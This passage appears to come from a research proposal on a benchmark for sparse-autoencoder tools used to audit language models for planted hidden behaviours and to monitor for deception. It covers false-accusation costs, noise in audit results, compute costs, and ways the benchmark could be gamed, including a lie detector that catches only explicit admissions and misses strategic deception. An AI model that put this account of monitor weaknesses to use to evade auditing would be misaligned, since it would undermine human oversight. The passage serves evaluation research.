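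The proposed test should therefore include models without a planted flaw and record three things: flaws found per hour, false accusations, and the gain over the same auditor without the tool. Suppose an auditor without an SAE spends 40 hours on 20 models, finds four flaws and makes two false accusations. With the SAE, the auditor finds six flaws in the same time but makes six false accusations. The rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15 flaws per hour. But if it takes five hours to clear up each false accusation, the rates are

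$$\frac{4}{40 + 2 \times 5} = 0.080 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6}{40 + 6 \times 5} \approx 0.086$$

and most of the gain disappears.

The benchmark's builders would have to test each unexpected accusation before counting it as false, because an auditor could report a real flaw that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models may have kept such flaws from the original Llama model.

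Audit results are also noisy. AuditBench has 896 audits per tool, and with a success rate of about 40%, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the true success rates of different SAE methods had the same standard deviation, half the variance in the results would be noise. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be measured as about 0.35, and the test would need about 60 methods instead of 29.

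### Costs

Training 29 methods on SynthSAEBench with five random seeds each, at 20 minutes per run, takes only about 48 hours on one GPU. Chanin puts the cost of properly testing one change on a language model at more than $1,000. At that rate, testing all 29 methods would cost at least $29,000, and probably much more on a model as large as the ones in AuditBench.

Running AuditBench in full for 29 methods would take about 26,000 audits and about 650 million tokens of auditor output. Human auditors could not feasibly do that many. Monitoring tests take much less compute, because the experimenter can save the activations once and reuse them for every method. It would make sense to start with monitoring and the imitation of a perfect SAE, and to run the full set of audits only if auditors benefit from that imitation.

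### How people could game the benchmark

A developer who knows the generator's settings could tune an SAE to them, even without meaning to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a method that makes assumptions about how often features fire. The method recovered 100% of the planted features when the data met those assumptions and 3.9% when they didn't. The organisers could prevent such tuning by drawing new settings from a wide range after all the methods are final.

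Auditors could learn the answers in advance, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 14 behaviours and future language models may well be trained on text that describes them. An auditor that knew the list could name ten of the 14 at random and be right 71% of the time without investigating anything, more than the 58% achieved with the best tool. New, unpublished behaviours would solve this, as long as the organisers replaced them regularly and allowed fewer guesses.

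A monitor can also score well because of something that makes the test easy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every strategic deception. Testing on held-out data from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. The organisers would need people to try to defeat the best monitors, and would have to add the successful attacks to the next version of the test.
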